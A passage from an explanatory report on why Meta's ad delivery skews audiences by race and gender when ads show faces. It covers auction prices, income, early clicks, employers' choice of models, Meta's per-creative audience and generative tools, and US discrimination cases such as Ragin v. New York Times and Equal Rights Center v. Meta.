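Facebook has since withdrawn the categories, but a delivery system can use the same behaviour without them. If congruent skew depends on this behaviour, it should be stronger in states where the groups' habits differ more. Florida and North Carolina, the two states in the 2022 portrait experiment, are both former slave states, so the results may overstate the skew elsewhere. Repeating the experiment in other regions would test this, though in most states the researchers would have to guess users' race.

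### The price of reaching each group

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) gives the best-known evidence that price can skew delivery. Lambrecht and Tucker advertised information about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) on Facebook in 191 countries, and left each ad open to all adults. Facebook showed the ads about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 25 to 54. Yet women clicked on 0.167% of the ads they saw, compared with 0.131% for men.

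The researchers first ruled out a lack of women on Facebook as the cause, since women made up 54% of its US users and were more active than men. The gap also did not vary with women's education, their participation in the labour force or a World Bank index of gender equality, as it might have if the system had learned local prejudices.

They then collected the bids that Facebook recommended for reaching each group. These averaged 45 cents per click and were about 5 cents higher for women. Data from an online retailer suggested that shops could afford to pay more for women's clicks because women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to buy. The STEM advertiser paid 12 cents per click for both sexes, but this doesn't rule out a difference in price, because it had set the same maximum bid for everyone and would have lost the more expensive auctions for women.

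Lambrecht and Tucker call the evidence from recommended bids suggestive. The bids for women and men differ by about 12% of the average, but women's click rate was 27% higher than men's, which helps an ad win the auction. The price difference can outweigh that advantage only if women also click more on competing ads, or if Facebook underestimated their interest in STEM careers.

Three other platforms also showed the ad more often to men than to women. Google showed it 38,000 times to men and 26,817 times to women, and Twitter showed it 66,243 times to men and 52,363 times to women. The gap was proportionally largest on Instagram, which showed it 9,595 times to men and 1,560 times to women. Women there also clicked less than men, so click forecasts may have added to the effect of price. When the researchers tried to balance the audience on Facebook by running separate campaigns for men and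 women, Facebook rejected the ads because it did not allow employment ads to target one gender.

The STEM test used one ad. When paired ads compete for the same users at the same time, price alone can't explain a difference between their audiences. Within each group, an ad's reach depends on how often the platform values it above the best rival ad. Both ads face the same competition, so if the platform gives both pictures the same value for each group, they reach the same mix of people, even if one group is more expensive to reach.

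Price can still shift both audiences together. Suppose Black users in the earlier example were half a cent cheaper to win, so that the best rival ads for them were worth between 1 and 3 cents. The ad with the Black model would then win all 1,000 Black users and 450 white users, making its audience 69% Black. The ad with the white model would win 500 Black users and 350 white users, making its audience 59% Black. The lower price would make both audiences mostly Black, as they were in the all-ages portrait campaign, but the 10-point difference between the ads would depend on their different forecasts.

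Price can give paired ads different audiences even when both groups have the same tastes. With the same prices, suppose the platform forecasts a 3.0% click rate for one picture and 2.0% for the other, regardless of the viewer's race. The more popular picture wins 1,000 Black and 750 white users, while the less popular one wins 500 and 250. The less popular picture's audience is 67% Black, compared with 57% for the more popular one, because the less popular picture wins mainly the cheaper auctions.

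General popularity could have produced the 2022 results if Black users were cheaper to reach and Facebook expected all users to click less on pictures of Black people. Ads with Black models did better on Taboola, which makes the second condition doubtful. Facebook would also tend to bid more for the weaker ad to spend that ad's budget, which would reduce the effect. General popularity may still account for part of the skew, particularly in tests with only a few pictures.

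### Differences in income

Race and income are related in the United States, so a system might appear to sort users by race when it has learned to sort them by income. For this to explain the skew in paired ads, people in poorer and richer areas would have to respond differently to pictures of Black people. The racial skew should then disappear when the Black and white users in the target audience live in equally poor areas.

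Kaplan and colleagues tested this in an appendix to the portrait study. They had no data on individual incomes, so they used the poverty rate in each voter's ZIP code (postal area). Half of the white voters on the original lists lived in areas with a poverty rate of 12% or less; for Black voters, the figure was 16%. They removed about 40% of the names, leaving the same distribution of local poverty for each combination of race, gender and state.

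They then tried to run the 100 stock photographs again, but Facebook rejected over 95% of the ads. After an appeal, it still refused 44 pictures in at least one of the two campaigns. Facebook had accepted all of these pictures before, and it let some of them run in one new campaign but not the other. The researchers did not find out why. They removed the 44 pictures from both campaigns and discarded others to keep race, age and gender balanced, which left 24 ads in each.

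A picture of a Black person raised the Black share of the audience by 8.5 percentage points in this test, compared with 18.1 in the original all-ages campaign. The 8.5-point increase was statistically significant, so local poverty does not explain the whole skew.

It is unclear whether poverty explains the other half. With 24 pictures, the estimate has a margin of error of roughly 5 or 6 points, and the campaigns ran at different times with different pictures. The rejections may also have removed pictures that would have produced a larger or smaller skew. On the other hand, matching by ZIP code leaves some economic differences in place, because Black and white residents of the same area can have very different incomes and savings. Kaplan and colleagues say they can't determine how much of the effect is economic. A larger test that ran the matched and unmatched lists on the same day, with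 the same pictures, would give a better answer.

### Early clicks

A delivery system can also create a skew by reacting to chance differences in early clicks. Suppose it shows a new picture to 100 Black and 100 white users, and each user has a 2% chance of clicking. About four times in five, one group will click more than the other by luck. If the system then shows the picture more often to the group that is ahead, the other group has fewer chances to catch up, and the early lead may last for the rest of a short campaign.

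*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of how comment sections affect behaviour, describes early engagement as a possible cause of divergent delivery, in which different versions of an ad reach different kinds of people. To limit the risk, the researchers ran their ads for several weeks on a budget large enough to reach nearly everyone in a chosen area. That left the platform little choice about who saw each version. Most advertisers reach too few people to rule out the problem this way.

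If lucky clicks caused the skew, its direction would vary from picture to picture. Some pictures of Black people would be shown disproportionately to white users, and the effects would largely cancel out over 50 pictures. The racial skew in the 2022 portraits was too consistent across pictures to be luck, although early clicks could amplify a real difference in how the groups respond.

If this explanation is right, skew should also start small and grow. Some of it clearly does not, since in the 2019 tests audiences differed from the start of a run, and researchers traced part of the difference to automated processing of the image. Hourly figures for the portraits would help show whether early clicks then widened the gap.

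### Slower learning about smaller groups

A platform may also need longer to learn how a small group responds. Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) tested this on Google in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*. An earlier study by Latanya Sweeney had found that Google searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more ads for criminal background checks.

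The researchers set up 865 campaigns, each placing the same ad about government jobs next to searches for one full name. Average click rates were low for both groups, at 0.53% for Black names and 0.56% for white names. Google gave the ad a low quality score whenever it had enough data to score it, but this took longer for the Black names because people searched for them less often. After six weeks, 22% of the Black-name campaigns were still eligible to run, compared with 11% of the white-name campaigns. Among names with similar search volumes, the researchers found no significant difference.

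In a second test, they placed an ad about employment discrimination next to searches that combined "discrimination" with the name of a religious group. Within a day, Google had given low scores to the ads for "jewish" and "muslim" after 18 and 20 impressions. Ads for rarer searches, such as "hindu", had received no more than two impressions each and remained eligible. Learning can therefore begin to separate groups quickly.

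The researchers illustrate why this matters with a group of 300 Black people and a group of 3,000 white people. If a system needs to show an unwanted ad to 100 people in each group before dropping it, a third of the Black group will see it, compared with about 3% of the white group.

This evidence concerns the names people searched for, not the searchers' race, so its link to congruent skew is indirect. Slower learning predicts that members of a small group will see more unsuitable ads of every kind, whoever is pictured, but not that Black users will see more pictures of Black people in particular. The 2022 target lists also held equal numbers of Black and white voters, so Facebook had no shortage of Black users when learning how people responded to a new picture. It may still have had less older data on Black users, since that data came from the whole population. This could make its forecasts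 for them less accurate, but there is no obvious reason for the errors to favour faces of the same race.

### What only the platform's data could settle

Outside researchers could test the response explanation a little further by adapting the voter-list method to count clicks by race and comparing the results with the pattern in the example. They would need figures like those Facebook gave Matthew and colleagues, which included clicks as well as impressions in each media market. They would also need a large campaign, because reliably distinguishing a click rate of 3.0% from one of 2.4% takes about 11,000 viewers in each group.

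Even then, they would see clicks only from the people whom Facebook had chosen, a problem that also affects the likes on the wedding pictures. Separating the explanations properly would take records that only the platform has:

| Platform data | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The forecasts for both pictures for each user, before either ad runs | Whether the skew comes from earlier learning or from clicks on the new ads |
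| The value of the rival ads in each auction | How much skew would remain if every group cost the same to reach |
| The same forecasts, compared among users with similar incomes | Whether race still predicts the forecast once income is equal |
| Clicks from users chosen at random | Whether the forecasts match how people respond |

With the first two records, a platform could recalculate who would have won the auctions if both pictures had received the same forecasts, keeping the original prices. If the difference between the audiences vanished, the forecasts caused it. Repeating the calculation with equal prices and the original forecasts would measure how much price had increased or reduced the skew.

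Researchers can get such data when Meta cooperates. Burtch and colleagues, who worked with the company's data, also examined 3,204 tests that compared people eligible to see an ad with a control group that was not. They explain that divergent delivery arises only when a test compares one ad with another. A similar study of pictures of people would also need a reliable measure of race. Meta does not collect this information, but voter records could supply it for some states.

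The random sample matters most for judging the system. Suppose Black users are 10% more likely than white users to click on a picture of a Black person, but the platform predicts 40%. The direction of the skew would reflect real behaviour, but most of its size would come from the platform's error. Advertisers would lose clicks from white users who would have responded if they had seen the ad. Because the platform rarely shows them such ads, its ordinary click data would contain little evidence of the mistake.

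## Advertisers who choose or generate pictures for a particular group

Congruent skew can arise only after an advertiser has chosen whom to picture. In January 2023, Nagaraj Rao and Korolova collected thousands of pictures from job ads on Facebook to see how employers make that choice. Among advertisers who pictured workers, 57% of those recruiting truck drivers showed only men, and 42% of those recruiting nurses showed only women. With newer tools, an advertiser can instead supply several pictures and let the platform pick one for each viewer.

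### Pictures of truck drivers and nurses

The pictures came from the Facebook Ad Library, a public search tool for current ads. The library has no list of employers and stops loading results after a few hundred, so the researchers searched for "truck driver a", "truck driver b" and so on through the alphabet, and did the same for nurses. They downloaded the pictures from all the current ads of every advertiser they found. They chose these two jobs because both had thousands of ads and a workforce made up mostly of one gender (91.9% of US truck drivers are men, and 87.9% of nurses are women).

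After software had identified duplicates, two people labelled each distinct picture by the apparent gender of the workers in it. They ignored anyone else, such as a nurse's patients or a driver's family. The researchers left out 47 truck-driver advertisers and 58 nursing advertisers whose pictures were unclear or divided the labellers. Of the 399 and 302 that remained, 159 and 259 pictured at least one worker:

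| Distinct pictures used | Truck-driver advertisers showing only men | Nursing advertisers showing only women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 of 33 (76%) | 45 of 64 (70%) |
| 2–5 | 42 of 59 (71%) | 48 of 107 (45%) |
| 6–9 | 13 of 28 (46%) | 8 of 49 (16%) |
| 10–14 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 15 or more | 4 of 29 (14%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| All | 90 of 159 (57%) | 108 of 259 (42%) |

Advertisers with few pictures account for most of the one-gender campaigns, and an employer with a single picture of one driver can show only one gender. If such employers picked a driver at random from the workforce, about 92% of them would picture a man, but only 76% did. For nurses, a random choice would lead 88% to picture a woman, but only 70% did.

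The same is true of employers who used many pictures. The researchers looked separately at 40 advertisers with at least 15 distinct pictures, five or more of which showed people. Men appeared in 83% of the truck-driver pictures that showed people, and women in 71% of the nursing ones. Both figures are far from an even split, though closer to it than the workforce is.

The researchers also give extreme examples. Total Nurses Network used ten pictures, all of women, and HireMaster used seven pictures of drivers, all of men. These are weak evidence of intent, because ten nurses drawn at random from the workforce would all be women more than a quarter of the time, and seven truck drivers would all be men more than half the time.

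The practice is also less common than the headline figures suggest, because most truck-driver advertisers pictured no driver, often showing just a truck, and 23% pictured only men. Five truck-driver advertisers went against the stereotype by picturing only women, and four nursing advertisers did so by picturing only men, mostly with a single picture.

Nagaraj Rao and Korolova acknowledge that whether these choices count as skewed depends on the benchmark. They ask whether a trucking company should be free to use men in 92% of its pictures because 92% of drivers are men, or should aim for parity, but they don't settle on an answer. Under the first standard, most of the employers in their sample would not count as skewed, but they could also go on presenting the job as one for men.

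### Employers who pictured more women and Black people

A second part of the study provides evidence against stereotyping. In October and November 2021, the researchers collected ads from 15 recruiters, including Best Buy, Lyft, UPS and the New York Police Department. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to count the people in each picture by apparent gender and race. They compared the counts with national statistics for each occupation.

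Ten of the 15 pictured a larger share of women than the occupation has, and four pictured a smaller share. Eight over-represented Black people and one under-represented them. Twelve under-represented white people and none over-represented them. The remaining comparisons were inconclusive.

The result for white people is probably exaggerated. US labour statistics count most Hispanic workers as white, but the labellers put Hispanic people in a separate category. The labellers also counted everyone in a picture, including people who were not doing the advertised job. Still, these recruiters do not seem to have used pictures to keep women or Black people away.

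The researchers are more suspicious of Monster, a site that collects job listings. In 2021, the people pictured in its ads for technician jobs were 28% women and 21% Black, while those in its ads for engineering jobs were 45% women and 48% Black. The pictures were generic and did not appear on the employers' own pages, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of deliberate discrimination. That interpretation is hard to accept for the engineering ads, where the shares of women and Black people were far higher than in the engineering workforce. By October 2022, most of Monster's ads used one picture of a mixed group, and the shares of women and Black people pictured were nearly the same for every job.

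The Ad Library does not show budgets, targeting or the number of people reached for job ads. The study therefore measures what employers published, but it can't establish who saw the pictures or how many people the pictures discouraged.

### Does delivery amplify a small imbalance?

To connect employers' choices with delivery, Nagaraj Rao and Korolova offer a calculation. They use the lumber ad from the 2022 experiment, which reached an audience that was 28% Black with a white man's face and 55% Black with a Black man's. Suppose an employer runs 100 such ads, 51 picturing white men and 49 picturing Black men, and each gets the same number of impressions. The white share of the audience is:

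0.51 × 72% + 0.49 × 45% = 58.77%

The other 41.23% is Black. The researchers conclude that "algorithmic amplification" has turned a 2-percentage-point imbalance in pictures into a gap of about 17.5 points in delivery.

Repeating the sum with other mixes of pictures shows that this is wrong:

| Pictures of white men | Pictures of Black men | White share of audience | Gap between white and Black shares |
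|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 58.5% | 17.0 points |
| 51% | 49% | 58.8% | 17.5 points |
| 67% | 33% | 63.0% | 26.0 points |
| 100% | 0% | 72.0% | 44.0 points |

With pictures split 50/50, the gap is already 17 points. The imbalance in the pictures adds only half a point, and the rest follows from the delivery rates the researchers assumed. They give the 50/50 result in a footnote but do not draw this conclusion from it.

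Their second example has two white men in three ads and produces a 26-point gap. Here the choice of pictures matters more, but it still accounts for only 9 of the 26 points. The imbalance in the pictures themselves is 33 points, so the calculation shrinks it. In general:

gap in audience = 17 + 0.27 × gap in pictures

The 0.27 is the difference between the two white shares, 72% and 45%. Since two shares can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, this multiplier can't exceed 1. Under the researchers' assumptions, delivery can pass on an imbalance in pictures in full or in part, but can't amplify it.

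The constant 17 is specific to lumber, a job whose ads reached a relatively white audience whoever was pictured. Averaged over all 11 jobs in the experiment, ads with a white man's face reached an audience that was 57% Black, and ads with a Black man's face reached one that was 64% Black. An even split of these pictures would then give an audience that is 60.5% Black, a gap of 21 points in the other direction. Using slightly more pictures of white men would narrow that gap.

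Amplification is possible if the ads get unequal numbers of impressions. When the wedding photographs shared a budget, Meta's software spent 64% of the money on the half that pictured lighter-skinned models. An employer who uploads equal numbers of pictures of two groups and lets the software divide the budget could therefore show pictures of one group far more often than pictures of the other.

### Fitting the picture to the viewer

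In the portrait experiments, each picture had its own ads, and the platform chose who saw them. An advertiser can also put several pictures into one ad and let the platform choose which one to show each person. According to Meta's *Asset Feed Spec*, a developer guide updated in June 2026, the advertiser can either write rules for which pictures and words appear or let Meta automatically deliver different combinations to different users.

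Automatic selection doesn't necessarily match pictures to viewers by race, even where separate ads would. In the earlier example of two ads, both groups preferred the Black model, but the audiences still differed by race because Black users' preference was stronger. If one ad instead contains both pictures and the platform shows each viewer the one they are more likely to click, everyone sees the Black model.

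If white users were instead more likely to click on the white model, each viewer would see a model of their own race. A job ad could then reach a balanced audience while viewers of different races saw different workforces. An auditor who counted only the ad's total audience would find no skew, and would need to count the audience for each picture separately to detect the match.

Outside advertising, companies also choose pictures for particular groups. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova mention complaints that Netflix promoted some shows with posters of only Black characters, even when those characters appeared briefly.

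Trade advice encourages advertisers to supply the variety that such systems need. DeFazio (2026), in *Meta Ads*, recommends varying the presenters, messages and offers so that Meta has more combinations to match with different audiences. B&T's *Creative Is The New Targeting*, which passes on tips from Meta, describes how the beer brand Carlton Dry used a range of online creators to appeal to young adults. The campaign raised viewers' liking for the brand by 5.5 percentage points more than a usual campaign. This success story was selected for marketing and does not isolate the effect of who appeared in the videos.

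### Choosing an age and gender for each picture

On 19 October 2026, Meta gave advertisers a more direct way to match pictures to viewers. *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), Meta's list of updates for developers, calls the feature "creative audience pairing". Normally an advertiser chooses ages and genders for an *ad set*, a group of ads with the same target audience. With pairing on, the advertiser can also set an age range and gender for a whole ad or for a single picture or video within it. The settings for a single picture override those for the ad. Meta's *Multi-media ads* says one ad can hold up to ten pictures and videos, so an advertiser could prepare several versions for different groups.

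*Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the examples in Meta's announcement. A fashion retailer might decide that pictures of women's sweaters suit women and those of men's sweaters suit men. A financial company might label videos about retirement planning for people aged 50 to 65 and those about savings accounts for all ages. The per-creative audience feature does not offer race as an option.

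The ad set as a whole must include all genders and an age range that starts at 25 or younger and extends to 65. The advertiser also can't combine pairing with Meta's fully automated choice of audience.

Rijo notes that Meta has not explained how the labels affect delivery. They might be strict limits, so that a man would never see the women's sweater, or hints that the system weighs against its own forecasts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers creative ad targeting for specific audiences*, writes that the labels could help guide Meta's system, which is closer to the second interpretation. An outsider could test this by running two copies of an ad with the same picture, one labelled for women and one for men. If no men saw the copy labelled for women, the label would be a limit.

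It is also unclear whether employers, landlords and lenders can use the feature. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a set of rules updated in May 2026, covers ads for housing, jobs and financial products from advertisers who are based in the United States or who reach people in the United States, Canada or Europe. These advertisers can't choose a gender, and the age range is generally fixed at 18 to 65 and over. The limits apply to individual ads as well as ad sets, and Meta's systems reject campaigns that break them. These rules appear to bar an employer from labelling a picture of a male driver for men.

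Meta probably bars pairing in the restricted categories, but these documents do not confirm it. The rules for those categories predate pairing and do not mention it, and the October changelog entry does not mention the categories. An ordinary job ad would also meet the condition that the ad set stay open to all genders and a wide range of ages. Meta's retirement example adds to the doubt, because in the United States a company selling financial products would fall under the rules and could not set an age range of 50 to 65, though Meta may have had other markets in mind.

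The restrictions limit the choice of audience for a job ad but not the pictures in it, so an employer could supply several faces and let Meta use its forecasts to match them to users. The audience limits do not apply to political advertisers, so a campaign in the United States could label one video for young women and another for older men. Meta no longer runs political ads in the European Union.

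### What Meta's tools can generate

Advertisers no longer need a photograph of each group, since image generators can produce people of any appearance. The three tools described in Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, updated in June 2026, are more limited. One writes alternative versions of an ad's text, another extends a picture beyond its edges to fit more places on the screen, and the third puts new backgrounds, with different colours or patterns, behind products from an advertiser's catalogue.

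Only the background tool is described there as choosing an image based on expected response. Meta generates several backgrounds and delivers the version that the advertiser's audience "is most likely to respond to". Advertisers must opt in and can preview the results. Later that June, Meta added an option to turn a still picture into a short animation. None of these tools replaces the person in a picture with someone who resembles the viewer.

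Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* that Meta began offering selected advertisers a system that learns which of their ads perform well, generates new ones based on them and tests the results. If the system generates images of people, past delivery could influence whom it pictures. Suppose a company's ads with young women get the most clicks because the delivery system showed those ads to older men who click a lot. A tool that copies the most-clicked ads would produce more pictures of young women, whether or not those men were the customers the company wanted. No published test has established that this happens.

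Nagaraj Rao and Korolova cite research in which image generators depicted dental assistants and other care workers almost exclusively as women, and directors and chief executives as men. An employer who asks for a picture of a nurse without specifying a gender may get a woman every time. The researchers urge platforms not to steer advertisers into such choices.

### How people judge demographic targeting

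People can often tell from a picture whom an advertiser wants to reach, and they tend to think less of the advertiser for it. In *Fairness Perceptions in Demographic Targeting*, Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia (2025) report 14 experiments with 9,399 participants and two tests on Facebook.

Two of the experiments changed only the picture in an ad for a bank. Participants rated the fairness of the advertising strategy from 1 to 9. In the first experiment, the average rating was 6.49 when the picture showed people of one race and 7.57 when it showed a racially mixed group. In the second, it was 6.28 for a group of one gender and 7.67 for a mixed one. In a separate check, people considered the pictures about equally attractive, so the differences in ratings probably did not come from the pictures' general appeal.

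These effects are moderate, and even the single-race ad scored above the middle of the scale. Answering the question also required people to think about the company's strategy, which they might not do while scrolling. The pictures showed groups, and viewers may not draw the same conclusion from a portrait of one person, which can't show a mixture of races.

Telling people outright that they had been targeted had similar effects. In another experiment, participants read a scenario in which they saw a Facebook ad for an alcoholic drink and clicked "Why am I seeing this ad?". A screenshot then gave the reason as either their gender, age or race, or their being members of the general public. Fairness ratings averaged 5.67 after the demographic explanation and 6.85 after the general one. When the ad was for McDonald's, participants also chose between a $100 McDonald's gift card and a $50 Amazon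 one. After the demographic explanation, 24% took the McDonald's card, compared with 31% after the general one.

People in the targeted group also object to demographic targeting, not only those who feel left out. The researchers showed 490 Black participants a news story about a Toyota campaign. Those who read that Toyota had advertised in media popular with Black audiences rated the strategy 6.06, compared with 7.11 when the story described general media. Among 495 women who read about a snack company, the ratings were 6.33 for women's media and 7.39 for general media. But 164 business students surveyed by the same team did not consider demographic targeting less fair than advertising to everyone, so future managers may underestimate the reaction.

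Shaddy and colleagues say the judgements depend on whether the trait is relevant to the product, whether people can change it, and whether the company meant to treat groups differently. Participants were more accepting of targeting when a physical difference such as skin tone justified it, or when the company was small. They also preferred targeting by behaviour to targeting by demographic traits.

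Congruent skew is hard to fit into this account. The advertiser may not have intended it and the system probably predicts from behaviour, which should make people judge it less harshly. But the resulting audience can look much like one that an advertiser selected by race. The experiments did not test how people would judge a platform that produced such an audience on its own.

In the two Facebook tests, which reached more than 500,000 users, women were less likely to click on an ad that said it was "for women", although giving a reason based on nutritional needs reduced the difference. These tests measured real behaviour, but Facebook may have shown the two versions to different kinds of women, a problem known as divergent delivery.

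People may disapprove of this strategy and still be persuaded by a matching face. *Generative AI and Disinformation: Synthetic Diversity* describes a survey experiment that used AI to vary the presenter's ethnicity in political ads. Presenters of the viewer's own ethnicity won more support, even when the ad carried an AI label, and made viewers less sceptical of AI-assisted messages. Viewers who see only one version have little reason to suspect that others see a different presenter.

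### Reactions to generated models

How people respond to AI-generated models in commercial ads seems to depend on whom the models represent. *Synthetic Diversity* (Hadi, Uduehi and colleagues, 2026) reports online experiments in which companies disclosed that the models in their ads were AI-generated. According to a summary by the Advertising Research Foundation, the disclosure could lower people's opinion of a brand when the models were Black, because the brand seemed less authentic and less committed to diversity. The researchers found no similar effect for white models.

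A likely reason is that people take a picture of a Black model as a sign that the company has hired and paid one. A company that generates the picture appears inclusive without giving a Black model work. The same objection arises with body size. Southern Methodist University's article *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help* describes a study in which women saw fashion brands as hypocritical for promoting body positivity with AI-generated plus-size models and were less willing to buy from those brands.

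Both results depend on viewers knowing that a model is generated. Meta may put its AI notice beside the word "Sponsored", where people can see it, or inside a menu they have to open. A brand whose notice is in the menu may avoid most of the penalty, so the incentive to hire real models could depend on where Meta places the notice.

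## How discrimination law treats pictures and skewed delivery

Discrimination law can apply to an ad's message or to the way a company distributes it. A US landlord breaks housing law if an ad suggests a preference for white tenants. A platform may break other laws if it is less likely to show an offer to Black users, whatever the ad looks like. US courts applied the rules on messages to pictures of people long before online advertising. In 2025, a court in Washington, D.C. allowed a claim about distribution to proceed against Meta, and equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled on similar complaints against the company. None of these cases involved an audience that changed with the face pictured, but their reasoning suggests how such a case might go.

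### White models in housing ads

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans publishing a housing ad that "indicates any preference" based on race. In January 1989, the non-profit Open Housing Center and four Black people looking for homes in the New York area sued The New York Times under this rule. They said the newspaper's property ads had pictured thousands of people over 20 years, almost none of them Black. According to the lawsuit, the few Black people who appeared were usually doormen, maintenance workers, entertainers, athletes, small children or cartoon characters, and when an ad showed Black people as buyers or tenants, the home was in a mostly Black area.

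The Times disputed the charges. According to Southern Changes' *Lawsuit Alleges Bias in Real Estate Ads* (1989), a spokesman said the newspaper had written to property advertisers the year before, urging them to obey the law. In court, its lawyers argued for a narrow rule and gave burning crosses and swastikas as examples of what an unlawful ad might contain.

In *Ragin v. New York Times Company* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected this reading and let the case continue. The judges held that an ad breaks the rule if it suggests to an "ordinary reader" that a particular race is preferred or unwanted, and that the choice of models can suggest this. The advertiser's intent can be relevant evidence, but a plaintiff does not have to prove it. An advertiser who pictures only white people to attract a mostly white market can therefore break the law without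 hostility towards Black people.

The Times also warned that the rule would lead to racial quotas in advertising. The judges thought this fear was exaggerated, because advertisers already choose everything in their pictures, from the weather to the models' hair colour, and almost inevitably make a conscious decision about race.

On free speech, the appeals court relied on *Pittsburgh Press*, a 1973 Supreme Court case about a newspaper that printed job ads in separate columns for men and women. The Court had held that the First Amendment did not protect the columns because they furthered illegal discrimination in hiring. The appeals court applied the same reasoning to housing ads that indicate a racial preference.

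The ruling allowed the claim to go ahead but did not decide whether the Times had broken the law. The judges said that an ad showing one person or couple, run only two or three times, would normally be lawful. A housing complex that advertised several times a week for a year, with ads showing many white tenants and Black doormen, would have trouble defending itself. A court can't find a violation by adding together the ads of different advertisers.

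Luther Ragin, one of the plaintiffs, also sued a property company that had advertised apartments in the Times. After a trial, the judge found that its ads broke the law because they showed only white models. The Second Circuit affirmed the judgment in part and reversed it in part in *Ragin, Jr. v. The Harry Macklowe Real Estate Co*.

Rosman (1993), in *Ambiguity and the First Amendment*, objected that nobody has a clear way to establish what an ordinary reader perceives in an all-white ad. He also noted that judges had disagreed about who this reader is. The appeals court had suggested a reader of a particular race, while the trial judge in the apartment case had used a different standard. This could matter because a white reader may not notice something that puts a Black reader off.

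### Applying the ordinary-reader test to online ads

The test works well for newspapers because all their readers see the same ads. Online, a landlord could use equal numbers of pictures of Black and white couples and still give some users the impression that only one group is welcome.

The 2022 portraits suggest how often this might happen. With equal numbers of impressions for each race pictured, about 63% of the portraits shown to white users pictured white people. If a landlord's ads followed the same pattern and each showing were independent, a white user who saw three of them would have about a 25% chance of seeing only white couples, compared with 12.5% under even delivery. That user might infer a preference that the landlord didn't intend and that the full set of ads doesn't indicate.

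The housing rule applies more easily to a landlord whose ads picture only white couples, at least if the ads run often. It covers ads that would discourage Black readers from responding. But because delivery skews toward users who resemble the people pictured, fewer Black users see these ads. A person who never receives the ad misses the information itself and would need a different legal claim.

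The limit on combining advertisers also complicates a case against a platform. A delivery system may steer ads from thousands of landlords according to the faces in them, and the effect would be clearest when all those ads are examined together. Under the 1991 ruling, however, that pattern cannot by itself prove a violation of the rule on messages.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has a similar rule for job ads. It bars employers, unions and employment agencies from running ads that indicate a preference based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes an exception where religion, sex or national origin is a genuine requirement of the job, but has none for race. The wording is close enough to the housing rule that repeatedly choosing models from the same group could plausibly violate it, although the 1991 ruling concerned only housing.

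The job columns in *Pittsburgh Press* resemble skewed delivery more closely than the housing ads do, because the newspaper sorted jobs by the intended reader's sex. Unlike a Facebook user, though, a woman reading the newspaper could turn to the men's column.

Complaints about online job ads first focused on targeting. *Facebook EEOC Complaints*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union, describes charges that the group and others filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. They accused Facebook and ten employers of showing job ads only to men. In December 2022, Real Women in Trucking (2022), an organisation of female truck drivers, asked the same agency to investigate Meta for systemic gender and age discrimination in job advertising.

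### The audit of college ads

In a 2024 audit of education ads, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested whether Meta would reproduce an existing racial pattern in college enrolment that the advertiser had not requested. For-profit colleges in the United States enrol a disproportionate number of Black students, and regulators have accused several of misleading applicants. The researchers paired ads for real for-profit colleges with ads for public colleges and gave both the same target audience. If the delivery system had learned the enrolment pattern, the for-profit ads would reach a larger share of Black users than the public college ads.

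The researchers found this skew in their main comparison, which used neutral pictures, so the faces in the ads could not explain it. The skew tended to be larger in a further test with realistic pictures like those in the colleges' own advertising, some of which showed people. This fits the evidence from the portraits but says less about faces, because the colleges' pictures also differed in design and setting.

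Whether the pictures are neutral or realistic matters for deciding who is responsible for the skew. An advertiser that uses neutral pictures has done little to cause it beyond naming the college. If the pictures are realistic, the college's choice of models may have added to the skew, and a platform could try to put some of the blame on the college.

### The lawsuit over college ads

On 11 February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., sued Meta over this kind of skew. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses Meta of racial discrimination in access to higher education. It alleges that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. It also alleges that this deprives Black users of valuable information about public colleges and stigmatises them as less suited to those colleges.

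The case relies on local law. The D.C. Human Rights Act prohibits a "place of public accommodation" from denying anyone full and equal enjoyment of its services because of race. The Act defines the term to include any business that provides a service to people in the District, even if it has no premises there and charges nothing. The Equal Rights Center argues that personalised advertising is such a service, and that Meta gives Black users a worse version of it. It also argues that breaking the Human Rights Act in dealings with consumers violates the District's consumer protection law.

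In a second claim, the Equal Rights Center says Meta misleads its users. Meta tells them it matches people with relevant and valuable ads but, according to the center, does not disclose that it delivers education ads at least partly on the basis of race.

On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). Meta had argued, among other things, that the court should instead apply a separate provision of the Human Rights Act, which covers publishing ads that indicate a business will refuse someone service. Judge Williams disagreed because the Equal Rights Center's complaint was about who received the college ads, not what the ads indicated.

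This part of the ruling would help someone challenging congruent skew. A picture of one white student is probably lawful under the message rules, particularly if it runs only a few times, but under Judge Williams's approach the platform could still face liability for how it delivered that picture.

Meta also argued that the complaint did not adequately allege intentional discrimination or an unjustified *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice that applies to everyone harms one group more than others. Judge Williams held that the Equal Rights Center had met the requirements for a disparate-impact claim at this stage because it had identified a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, and a disparity that the practice allegedly caused.

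The ruling also makes it easier to bring such a case. People who never receive an ad usually don't know what they missed, so few could sue. D.C. consumer law lets a public interest organisation sue on their behalf, and Judge Williams accepted Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District as a sufficiently defined group.

At this stage, a judge must treat the complaint's factual allegations as true. Judge Williams wrote that the Equal Rights Center had made an archetypal *allegation* of a violation, which it still has to prove. Her order appears to be the latest ruling in the case. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying under the radar*, overstates the ruling by writing that the court held Meta's conduct to be "archetypal" discrimination. Brody is more persuasive in arguing that state consumer law gives civil rights groups a way to challenge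 algorithms while the federal government is doing less to enforce civil rights.

### Who is responsible under Section 230

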